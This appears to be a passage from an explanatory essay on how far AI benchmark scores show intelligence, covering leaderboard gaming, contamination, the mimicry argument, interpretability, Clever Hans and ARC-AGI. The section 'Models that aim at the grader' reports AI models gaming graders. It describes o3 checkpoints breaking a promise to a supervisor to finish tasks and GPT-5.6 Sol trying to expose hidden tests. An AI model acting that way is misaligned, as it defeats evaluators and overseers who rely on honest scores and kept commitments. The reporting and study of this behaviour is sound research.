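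Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has models on it. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply ignored the complaint about cherry-picking. LMArena has since promised that if a company tests more than ten versions of a model at once, it will mark the model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. Luck probably accounts for little of the gain by now, but tailoring a model to the site may account for more, and its effect is harder to estimate.

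### Models that aim at the grader

So far, people have raised the scores, but a model can also learn to do this itself. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Some models may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, whether or not it is what the developers wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like an honest one whenever the grader rewards what the developers wanted.

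They therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos which implied that the grader prefers, say, single quotation marks in code, while users prefer double ones.
2. They trained a second copy on similar documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy tends to write whatever it thinks the grader likes, the model is reward-seeking.

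The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

The researchers then tested four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. This trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders.

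In one experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 percent.

The study did not measure how much reward-seeking adds to benchmark scores, and these versions of o3 are not the ones OpenAI released. But a reward-seeking model would score especially well on tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro whose tests accept incomplete fixes. New questions would not solve the problem, because a model can try to satisfy the grader on a question it has never seen. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from the evaluation group METR, in which GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code designed to reveal a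 task's hidden tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI security evaluation had tried to learn how its scoring worked.

### Why flawed benchmarks still worked

Benchmarks in image recognition worked well for years, despite the many ways to inflate a score. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test in 2019, models scored lower but stayed in largely the same order. If the leaders had got ahead mainly by exploiting quirks of the old images, they should have dropped in the ranking.

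The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks invite gaming. Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online and used it repeatedly. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories.

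Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and their order on ImageNet carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built ImageNot to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy figures don't carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main thing science gets from benchmarks.

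Language models make this harder in three ways. First, they train on huge and mostly undisclosed collections of text, whereas competitors on ImageNet generally trained on the same pictures. A worse model can therefore rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who prepared better for an exam. His remedy is to give every model the same practice material just before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

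Another difficulty is that leaderboards combine many tests into one ranking, because language models can do almost any task. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on five tasks, and model A beats model B on three of them. A leads, with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now someone adds a weak model, C, which never beats B and beats A only on the two tasks that A lost to B. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead, although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way. Rankings that combine more varied tasks are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

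Finally, models are becoming too good for people to mark their work. Researchers can use other models as judges, but these are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct this bias using some human marking. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best of these methods helps no more than doubling the amount of human marking would.

### Levels, rankings and trends

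Absolute scores are the least trustworthy. A model that scores 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified may not be able to fix 80 percent of software problems, or even 80 percent of the problems in the test, because leaked fixes raise the score and faulty tests lower it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it. The inflation of GSM8K scores is better understood, because comparison with GSM1k puts it at roughly 8 points at most for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

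Rankings are more reliable than scores, provided that the gaps are large or the models had similar chances to prepare. Among the models in the GSM1k study, a lead of 20 points on GSM8K was too large for memorised questions to explain, while a lead of 5 points could have been due to them. On Chatbot Arena, two identical copies of a model were ranked with four others between them, so the order of neighbouring models there means very little. Hardt's remedy would make close comparisons fairer by showing which model does best after equal practice, but someone choosing a model to use today may not care why one is better prepared.

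A single test can still show progress when many of its questions are faulty, because the faults were there from the start. If 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, the least favourable assumption about progress is that the earliest model solved none of them and the latest solved all of them. Even then, the share of sound tasks that models solved would have risen from 33 to 72 percent in eight months. Broken tasks therefore can't explain most of the improvement. Contamination could explain some of it, since newer models have had more opportunity to train on the answers, but measuring how much would require new tasks.

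A plateau in scores can also be misleading, because it may reflect faults in the benchmark rather than the limit of models' ability. Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed at around 81 percent. At least 16 percent of its problems had serious faults, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly have scored much above 84 percent, however good it was at programming.

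## Whether success by imitation counts as evidence

New questions and better graders would fix most of the faults in a benchmark like SWE-bench, but they would leave a more general doubt about language models. These models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. People have minds, and a system that predicts their words well will sound as if it has one too, whether or not it does. If so, human-like answers from a language model are much weaker evidence of a mind than the same answers from a person.

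### The mimicry argument

The most careful version of this objection is about consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, take their idea of mimicry from biology. A gopher snake has no venom, but it looks and sounds like a rattlesnake when it shakes its tail in dry brush. It does this only because of how predators react, so its rattle isn't a reliable sign of a venomous bite, as a rattlesnake's is.

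The definition of mimicry involves a model (the rattlesnake), a mimic (the gopher snake) and a receiver (the predator). The model has an observable feature, S1, that normally indicates some further feature, F. The mimic has a similar one, S2. This counts as mimicry if the best explanation of S2 is how the receiver reacts to the resemblance, rather than the mimic having F. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on fits the definition, because it makes that sound because children take it for a greeting, not because it intends to greet anyone.

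Copying is not mimicry when it comes from understanding. If an adult calls an unfamiliar object a "blicket" and a child repeats the word, the child sounds like the adult but says the word because they understand what it refers to.

With this definition, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system is a mimic, the fact that it shows S2 is not normally enough reason to infer that it has F.
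2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics. They show apparent signs of consciousness because their designers modelled them on people, for an audience that treats those signs in people as indicating consciousness.
3. So we can't infer that these systems are conscious from features that would normally indicate consciousness in a person.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Schwitzgebel and Pober defend the second by pointing to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Suppose a model answers that the capital of California is Sacramento. It would have answered differently if people had written something else, even if the capital were still Sacramento, and it would have given the same answer if the capital had changed but the texts had not.

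Most people also learned the capital of California from other people's words, so this test separates them from models less cleanly than it seems to. The clearer difference is that pretraining rewards only matching human text, whereas people's beliefs also have to work when they act on them. Later training does reward models for correct answers and successful actions, and Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that this means models are not pure mimics. They still think pretraining best explains why models sound like us.

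Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument does not show that a mimic lacks F. It only removes the default assumption that the mimic has it. The viceroy butterfly, a standard example of a mimic, might happen to be toxic to some predators. If an alien stepped out of a spaceship and greeted us, Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should presume that it was conscious, because it would be strange luck if humans were almost the only sophisticated creatures in the universe who were. A robot modelled on humans could give the same greeting without justifying that presumption, because imitation is another explanation for its behaviour.

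In their 2023 essay *What has feelings?*, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch had raised a similar worry about sentience, the capacity to feel. They call it the gaming problem. Researchers who study pain in animals look for behavioural signs, such as an octopus nursing an injured arm, which the animal has not learned from human descriptions of pain. A language model has learned from many descriptions of how people in pain talk and act, so it can produce the signs whether or not it feels anything.

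The gaming problem resembles Goodhart's law, but it can arise even when nobody is trying to optimize for the test. Training on human text makes a model more likely to pass a particular test for sentience, even if the developer has never heard of that test.

### From consciousness to intelligence

Schwitzgebel and Pober present their argument as a way to doubt that AI systems are conscious without denying that those systems might match or surpass people in behaviour. They don't claim that it works against intelligence. Whether it extends to intelligence depends on whether the sign is distinct from the thing it indicates. Someone who copies you when you hold up three fingers really is holding up three fingers. The copying is mimicry only if the gesture stands for something else, such as belonging to a club.

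An actor can play a surgeon convincingly without any medical skill, but an actor who has to beat a strong chess player on stage, without a script or prompter, has to play good chess. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many environments, as Legg and Hutter define it, then success across enough of them is a sample of that ability, even if the system succeeds by imitating people.

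Chollet's definition again separates imitation from intelligence, because it measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Human text contains an enormous number of solved problems, and a model might reproduce the solutions without being able to learn much for itself. One commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, argues that the intelligence belongs to the people whose work the software aggregates, not to the software.

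How much imitation can explain also depends on what judges the output. Mimicry works when the judge takes a resemblance as a sign of something else, as a person does when reading a fluent legal memo. Running a program tests whether it produces the right output, so looking like a good programmer's work doesn't help it pass. Weak graders can still let bad work through, as SWE-bench Pro's did with some incomplete fixes.

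Imitation may also require the ability it imitates. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that the obvious way for a creature to evolve to act as if it had a long-term memory is to evolve one. The same reasoning applies to predicting text. If a document contains "347 × 892 =", the right continuation is 309,524, and a system that has to continue millions of different sums correctly can hardly do so without some way of multiplying. How much ability imitation requires depends on how demanding the receiver is, and ELIZA needed very little because its users were easy to please.

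It should therefore be possible to find where a model only follows the text by looking for tasks on which it imitates well but performs badly. Another contributor to the Leiter discussion offers a possible example. Law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like actual judges. The contributor attributes this to models learning from written judgments, which leave out unwritten considerations that are often decisive. If so, the models imitate the published reasoning well but still misjudge what a court will do.

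### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen and colleagues think we should assess machines the way we assess other people. We infer that someone understands from their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their head. No single test is conclusive, but the evidence accumulates. On this view, general intelligence best explains why a system succeeds at many different things. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which excludes a pocket calculator however well it calculates.

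By their account, models had reached two of the three tiers of evidence, but not revolutionary discovery. Johnson notes that few humans reach that tier either, so nobody can reasonably require it for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided.

That last point is true, but it doesn't show that we are unfair to machines. We can learn a lot about a stranger from a short conversation because we know which abilities usually accompany conversation in people. Someone who can explain a recipe can almost certainly count the eggs. If abilities don't go together in the same way in a machine, we need to see more of them before drawing the same conclusion.

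Chen and colleagues also answer a series of objections, several of which philosophers took up in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*:

- **Models have no picture of the world.** Chen and colleagues reply that a system has such a picture if it can predict how things would turn out under other conditions. This makes the matter testable, though anyone who thinks understanding takes more than correct predictions will find the definition too generous.
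- **Models have no body.** They reply that we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't reduce his intelligence. Will Conner objects that Hawking was still an embodied person with goals of his own, and that the usual argument is about adapting to feedback from an environment, not about having a human body.
- **Models have no goals of their own.** They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked. Conner replies that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in new situations, and that the comparison does little to rule this out. It is also an awkward choice, because the Oracle's answers supposedly came from Apollo.
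- **Models make things up.** So do people, who have false memories and state them confidently. One commenter answers that a philosophy professor can usually say where their own knowledge runs out, while a model's mistakes are unpredictable.
- **Models need far more data than children.** Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. They are equally good at chess, but Chollet's point was that skill at chess isn't intelligence, and most people would suspect that the faster learner has more of it.

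Daniel Story finds a problem with the definition of general intelligence that Chen and colleagues start with. Some of the cognitive tasks that people do involve controlling their bodies, so a brilliant alien that communicates only by radio wouldn't meet the definition. Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body anthropocentric, but their own definition takes humans as its standard. They could leave motor tasks off the list, but they would then have to explain why those tasks don't count.

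*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, goes further and objects to the question. It argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This seems right about the term, but it doesn't settle the practical disagreement, since people still need to know which abilities a model has and whether its test results show them.

### The mimicry trap

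Another defence of machine intelligence criticises how sceptics treat evidence. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro describes people who are already committed to the view that a certain kind of being can't have an ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, they reinterpret it as imitation, instinct or memorisation, so that nothing could ever change their view.

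Some of the examples come from the biologist's own field. Researchers trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for a reward, and other bees learned by watching. When tested alone, the observers rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one the demonstrator had used, so they had not simply copied the movements. According to Gilestro, sceptics have responded to each such finding by insisting that insects are reflexive and that any flexibility is only apparent.

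Gilestro's most striking case is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African teenager in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. In 1772 printers refused to publish it because they didn't believe she could have written it. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and signed a statement that she was the author. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that the comparison with AI concerns only the form of the reasoning, and that the wrongs are not comparable.

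The printers suspected that someone else had written Phillis Wheatley's poems. This suspicion was prejudiced, but it was specific enough for an examination to refute. Jefferson did not dispute that the poems existed or offer another explanation that anyone could check, so no poem she wrote could have refuted his doubt.

To tell legitimate doubt from the trap, Gilestro proposes seven tests:

| Test | Question for the sceptic | Sign of the trap | Is one failure enough? |
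|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | No possible result would | Yes |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality unobservable? | The outputs match, but an "essence" is missing | Yes |
| Ontological precedence | Does the conclusion follow from what the system is? | The conclusion holds whatever the evidence | Yes |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to humans? | Machines face a different standard | No |
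| Goalposts | Did the criteria change once a system met them? | An accepted test loses its standing after a pass | No |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it works, not what it does? | The process disqualifies any performance | No |
| Contamination | Does having learned something disqualify it? | Training data count against a model, but schooling doesn't count against a person | No |

The last four can be reasonable objections in a particular case. For example, a critic who shows that test answers were in the training data has found a real fault. Gilestro treats these objections as symptoms only when someone uses them against every result.

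He also challenges sceptics to imagine models improving for years until they match experts on every kind of new task, and to say at what point they would concede. They must fix their criterion before the results come in, and it must be one that a test could measure and that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal.

Schwitzgebel and Pober mostly pass these tests. They say their argument would not apply to models trained mainly by direct engagement with the world, and they would apply it equally to a biological alien that had evolved to mimic conscious creatures. They don't treat mimicry as proof that a system lacks consciousness. They say less about what would establish that a mimic is conscious, because they doubt that any argument for this could currently win general agreement.

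Believers in machine intelligence should face the same challenge. Chen and colleagues give reasons why false statements, slow learning, and the lack of a body and independent goals don't count against general intelligence. Each reason may be sound, but together they raise the question of what failure would count. Gilestro recognises this, and thinks researchers should now start by assuming that these systems have some intelligence, then ask which failures would justify lowering that estimate.

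### Where training history enters the calculation

Gilestro proposes a Bayesian version of Turing's game. Turing looked only at behaviour because in 1950 nobody could predict what a thinking machine would be like inside. Researchers can now examine how models work, and Gilestro wants that evidence to count openly, whichever way it points. Let I be the hypothesis that a system is intelligent, B its behaviour, and M what we know about its design, training and internal workings. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

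$$\frac{P(I \mid B, M)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B, M)} = \frac{P(I \mid M)}{P(\text{not } I \mid M)} \times \frac{P(B \mid I, M)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I, M)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing the behaviour, and the second is the likelihood ratio of the behaviour. Gilestro uses M mainly to set the initial odds. He imagines finding one of today's language models on an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal workings but no record of how it was made. He thinks many people would start with a higher estimate of its intelligence.

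The mimicry argument is mainly about the likelihood ratio, and it matters in practice where training history enters the calculation. Once we learn that a system was trained on billions of human sentences, we should expect many unintelligent systems trained the same way to converse well too. Good conversation then raises the probability of intelligence much less than it otherwise would, just as a good test result does when developers have found tricks for passing the test.

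Training history affects the likelihood ratio, so the same model can provide weak evidence on one task and strong evidence on another. It counts heavily against small talk and professions of feeling, which are abundant in human text, and much less against a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved. If training history only lowered the initial odds, it would count equally against everything the model did.

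The formula also shows what is wrong with the essence in Gilestro's table. Suppose a critic says that real intelligence requires some further property, but that systems with and without it would have identical behaviour and internal workings. The likelihood ratio for that property is then always 1, so no observation could count for or against it. Gilestro does not object to unobservable things as such. Nobody sees an electron directly, but electrons affect what physicists observe.

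### Whether people and models are comparable

Two replies to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* criticise the comparison with people. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we have no alternative to explaining human behaviour by intelligence, because we don't fully know how minds produce it. Engineers designed language models to predict tokens (pieces of text), and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. Establishing general intelligence would therefore require behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

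No machine could meet this standard, because a complete account of a machine's mechanism would always account for its behaviour. By the same standard, if neuroscientists one day explained all our behaviour in terms of neurons, we would lose the evidence that we were intelligent. Gilestro responds similarly to the claim that models "just" predict the next token, pointing out that brains just pass electrical and chemical signals and it doesn't follow that people can't reason. An explanation in terms of circuits and one in terms of ability can both be true, as they are of a calculator that multiplies.

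Vannacci's argument is stronger if it is about what we know. Tim Maudlin gives a better version of it in the Daily Nous discussion. In a grocery store, you can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If you learned that many people had spent years making things that only look like fruit, and that the store might stock them, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, we can reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same answers once we know that engineers built the system that gave them. A commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance would be good enough on its own, and he said no, citing the look-up table that could in principle hold a reply to everything. That answer would fall into Gilestro's trap if Maudlin also refused to consider other evidence, but he says what matters is whether a system works in a way appropriately similar to how we do.

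Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer version of the other reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where they argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

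Quattrociocchi and colleagues take their main evidence about language models from a study in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. They say that the models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers. Gilestro reads the same study as an example of the double standard. He says that six models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 percent of the time and non-experts did no better than chance, yet the researchers described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge.

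Both readings are incomplete. The people's poor results are no reason to prefer their method, and a different way of reaching correct answers isn't necessarily worse. But the models may have been trained on a lot of text about which news outlets are reliable, so their success doesn't show that they can evaluate an unfamiliar source. A test with invented outlets would help distinguish that ability from knowledge of outlets' reputations. The models' overconfidence is a fault under either reading, because someone relying on them would act on verdicts that the evidence doesn't support.

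Quattrociocchi and colleagues also doubted that solving open problems was strong evidence of intelligence, because the early solutions mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were obscure. AI has since solved far more famous problems, which weakens that part of their case. Their complaint about reliability is less affected, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics and still fail at ordinary work.

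### Revising a test or moving the goalposts

People once treated chess as a sign of human intelligence, but many stopped once computers won. Gilestro reports the same pattern with Go, professional exams and mathematical olympiads. Critics can unfairly change the standard by rejecting each test as soon as a machine passes, but a pass can also show that the test was weaker evidence than people thought. Chess programs showed that a machine could play superbly and do nothing else, which was a good reason to think less of chess as a test.

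People who complain about moving goalposts often treat sceptics as one person. Block argued in 1981 that passing the Turing test wouldn't establish intelligence, so a philosopher who cites him today hasn't changed the criteria. Gilestro accepts this and directs the charge at those who took the test seriously until a machine passed it.

A rule of probability makes the charge more precise. Before a test, the probability that a system is intelligent must equal the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely the result is:

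$$P(I) = P(I \mid \text{pass})\,P(\text{pass}) + P(I \mid \text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})$$

It is inconsistent to treat a system's failures on a test as evidence against intelligence but its successes on the same test as no evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability that a system is intelligent at 0.3 and thinks it is equally likely to pass or fail. If a failure would lower that probability to 0.2, a pass must raise it to 0.4, since the two outcomes must average to 0.3.

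The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. In 2023 he cited models' trouble with simple mathematics and their failure to pass the Turing test. Gilestro complains that as models improved, the argument shifted to how they work, while the verdict stayed the same. Floridi can consistently hold that intelligence requires processing meanings and that models process only form. But anyone who used the failures as evidence against intelligence should change their view somewhat when the failures disappear, though the change may be small if unintelligent systems turn out to pass such tests often.

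A revision is principled if the critic identifies a way to pass the test without the ability, shows that some system uses it, and applies the revision to every test-taker who could pass that way, including people. Finding leaked answers in SWE-bench meets this standard. Saying that a model "doesn't really understand" its correct answers meets it only if the critic can name something the model will get wrong as a result.

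Supporters can move the goalposts too, by lowering the standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of doing this with AGI, a term that originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues could reply that they are describing general intelligence as people have it, and people are not robust at everything. Either way, relabelling a model's results doesn't change them, and a prediction that relied on the older meaning, such as that an AGI could take over an unfamiliar job, doesn't become true because a system meets the new definition.

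### What researchers find inside models

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it, but evidence about its internal workings sometimes can. The simplest such argument compares the model's size with that of its training text. Gilestro notes that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes and its training text 30 to 100 times as much, so the model can't have stored all of it. But it could easily have stored the answers to a few benchmarks, and compression doesn't require understanding, since ordinary file-compression programs do it too.

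Researchers learn more by examining particular computations. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular arithmetic, the kind we use with clocks, where 9 + 7 makes 4. The network at first memorised examples. With more training, it developed a method that treats numbers as angles and combines them using standard rules of trigonometry. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210 degrees. They add up to 480 degrees, which is a full turn plus 120 degrees, the position of 4. The network's correct answers might look the same at both stages, but only the later method works for sums it hasn't seen.

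In another experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves. They then used probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, to recover the position of the pieces on the board. The model's training included no board, yet it had developed an internal record of the game. This is good evidence against the idea that predicting text can yield only surface patterns.

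A probe may find information that the model never uses, so researchers also change part of the internal activity and check whether the output changes as expected. A team at Anthropic identified millions of features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for abstract ideas such as deception. The team found that holding a feature at a fixed level shifted the model's behaviour in predictable ways. Internal evidence can also reveal problems with a test. Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a model may represent the suspicion that someone is evaluating it without that suspicion appearing in its output.

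One contributor to the Leiter discussion thinks such work lets researchers ask whether a model uses a particular algorithm, and test the answer by intervening on the model. The contributor considers this a better question than whether models only "interpolate" between examples they have seen, because a text can differ from the training data in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the examples in some respect.

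Gilestro's review of these findings is selective in its emphasis, and he describes the methods as contested. Most of the clearest results concern small networks or narrow tasks. A sceptic can also accept that a model has an internal record of an Othello board but deny that it understands the game, since the record could exist just because it helps predict moves. This disagreement is substantive only if the sceptic expects the lack of understanding to make the model fail at something.

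Internal evidence also has to be calibrated. Researchers could recognise the clock method because they already knew what a correct procedure for modular arithmetic would look like. They can often establish that a model which adds correctly is really adding, and can do the same for other well-understood tasks one at a time. But they have no description of how general intelligence works, even in people, so they would not know which circuits to look for.

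## Tests designed to rule out memory and shortcuts

Nobody can yet find general intelligence by looking inside a model, but researchers can still build better tests. A pass is strong evidence of an ability when systems that lack it rarely pass. Testers therefore have to work out how a system could pass without the ability, then design the test to rule out each of those ways. Psychologists learned to do this with animals more than a century ago, most famously with a horse called Clever Hans.

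### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers to questions with a hoof. In 1904 a panel of experts looked for trickery and found none. Hans could answer strangers even when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out secret signals from his owner.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. In some trials the questioner held up a number card without looking at it. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the number and nearly always wrong otherwise. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that nobody present knew the sum, and Hans usually failed to add them. Hans also did badly when blinders hid the questioner from view.

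Pfungst worked out that the horse was responding to posture. People leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then unknowingly raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when they did. Pfungst confirmed this by moving his own head on purpose, which made Hans stop at whatever number Pfungst chose.

Hans was reading people, although arithmetic had seemed the only explanation left once the panel ruled out fraud. More questions of the same kind would not have exposed this, because a horse that could calculate and a horse that could read posture would both have answered them correctly. Pfungst's controls exposed it because the two horses would have behaved differently under them.

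### Controls for machines

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, treats Hans as a warning for AI research. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), she calls AI a kind of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers should study it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. Babies and animals cannot explain their answers, so psychologists spend years learning to design experiments that separate one explanation of a behaviour from another. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review), Mitchell complains that AI researchers have not generally adopted this discipline.

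One of Mitchell's examples closely resembles the case of the horse. A neural network learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs with high accuracy. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in pictures of malignant lesions. This is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to require. The shortcut would also raise the network's score on a test made up of similar photographs. Researchers could detect it by showing the network the same lesion with and without a ruler.

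To rule out memory, researchers can test a model only on problems too recent to be in its training data. This removes the suspected source of the answers, as hiding the questioner did with Hans. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

In 2024 Mitchell and Martha Lewis added a control for memory to letter puzzles. If "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? The answer is "ijkm", but a language model may have read many such puzzles, so Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet and gave the new order in the question. People still did well, while the accuracy of the GPT models of the time fell sharply. To make sure the models had understood the instructions, the researchers also checked whether they could identify the next letter in the scrambled alphabet. The result is weak evidence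 about current models, but the same design can be used to test them.

Like the 1904 panel, such controls rule out only the explanations someone has thought of. A model trained on much of the internet could have picked up shortcuts that nobody would guess.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, tried to avoid this problem by making every question new. His puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format:

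1. The test-taker sees at least two pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. In an easy puzzle, for instance, the first grid might contain a closed loop, and the second the same loop filled in with yellow.
2. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to draw the second.
3. Only an exact answer counts, and there are two attempts.

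A random guess is very unlikely to be right because the answer is a whole grid, with up to 30 rows and 30 columns and ten possible colours for each cell. Even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible answers, so two random guesses have about a two-in-a-billion chance of success. The designers give every puzzle a different rule so that solvers can't rely on memory. They use only concepts that children have by about age four, such as objects, inside and outside, and small numbers, so that further knowledge doesn't help.

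They also hide some of the puzzles. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has public puzzles for practice, 120 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 120 private ones for the final scoring of contests. The semi-private puzzles could leak, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company's computers.

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average test-taker scored 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2. People often give the human score as 100 percent because at least two members of the public solved each puzzle.

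A program called CompressARC can't have memorised anything, because it starts from scratch on every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It has 76,000 adjustable numbers, compared with hundreds of billions in a large language model, yet it solves 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Few people would call it generally intelligent, so a score of 20 percent on that version is weak evidence of general intelligence. CompressARC scores only about 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so the later version is better at excluding such systems.

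### How knowledge of the format leaked

Hiding the puzzles was not enough to rule out memory. People see ARC-AGI grids in colour, but a language model receives them as rows of digits. When ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions it gave the model mentioned neither colours nor the name of the test. Yet the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI uses for those digits.

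In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had trained on plenty of ARC-AGI material. Even if it had not seen any hidden puzzles, practice on the public ones could help because the two sets were similar enough. They believe such training was raising scores on both versions, but they could not tell by how much or whether developers had done it on purpose.

Recognising the colours doesn't solve a puzzle, so the evidence shows familiarity rather than cheating. Testers could estimate how much this familiarity helps by replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols. A system that had worked out the rule should do about as well as before, provided it could still read the grid.

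Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was fast. The best contest entry scored 24.03 percent on the private puzzles in 2025. The 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, and three other teams passed 85 percent. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* had interpreted the large drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of fundamental limits on how AI systems combine rules, but the 2026 contest scores show that whatever held systems back on these puzzles was not permanent.

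### Games without instructions

For the third version, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with games. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that players get no instructions and have to find out what their actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The later levels of each game combine its rules in harder ways. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

The scoring counts actions as well as successes. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with L levels, of which the player completes the first k:

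$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{T},\ \frac{1\,e_1 + 2\,e_2 + \dots + k\,e_k}{T}\right), \qquad T = 1 + 2 + \dots + L$$

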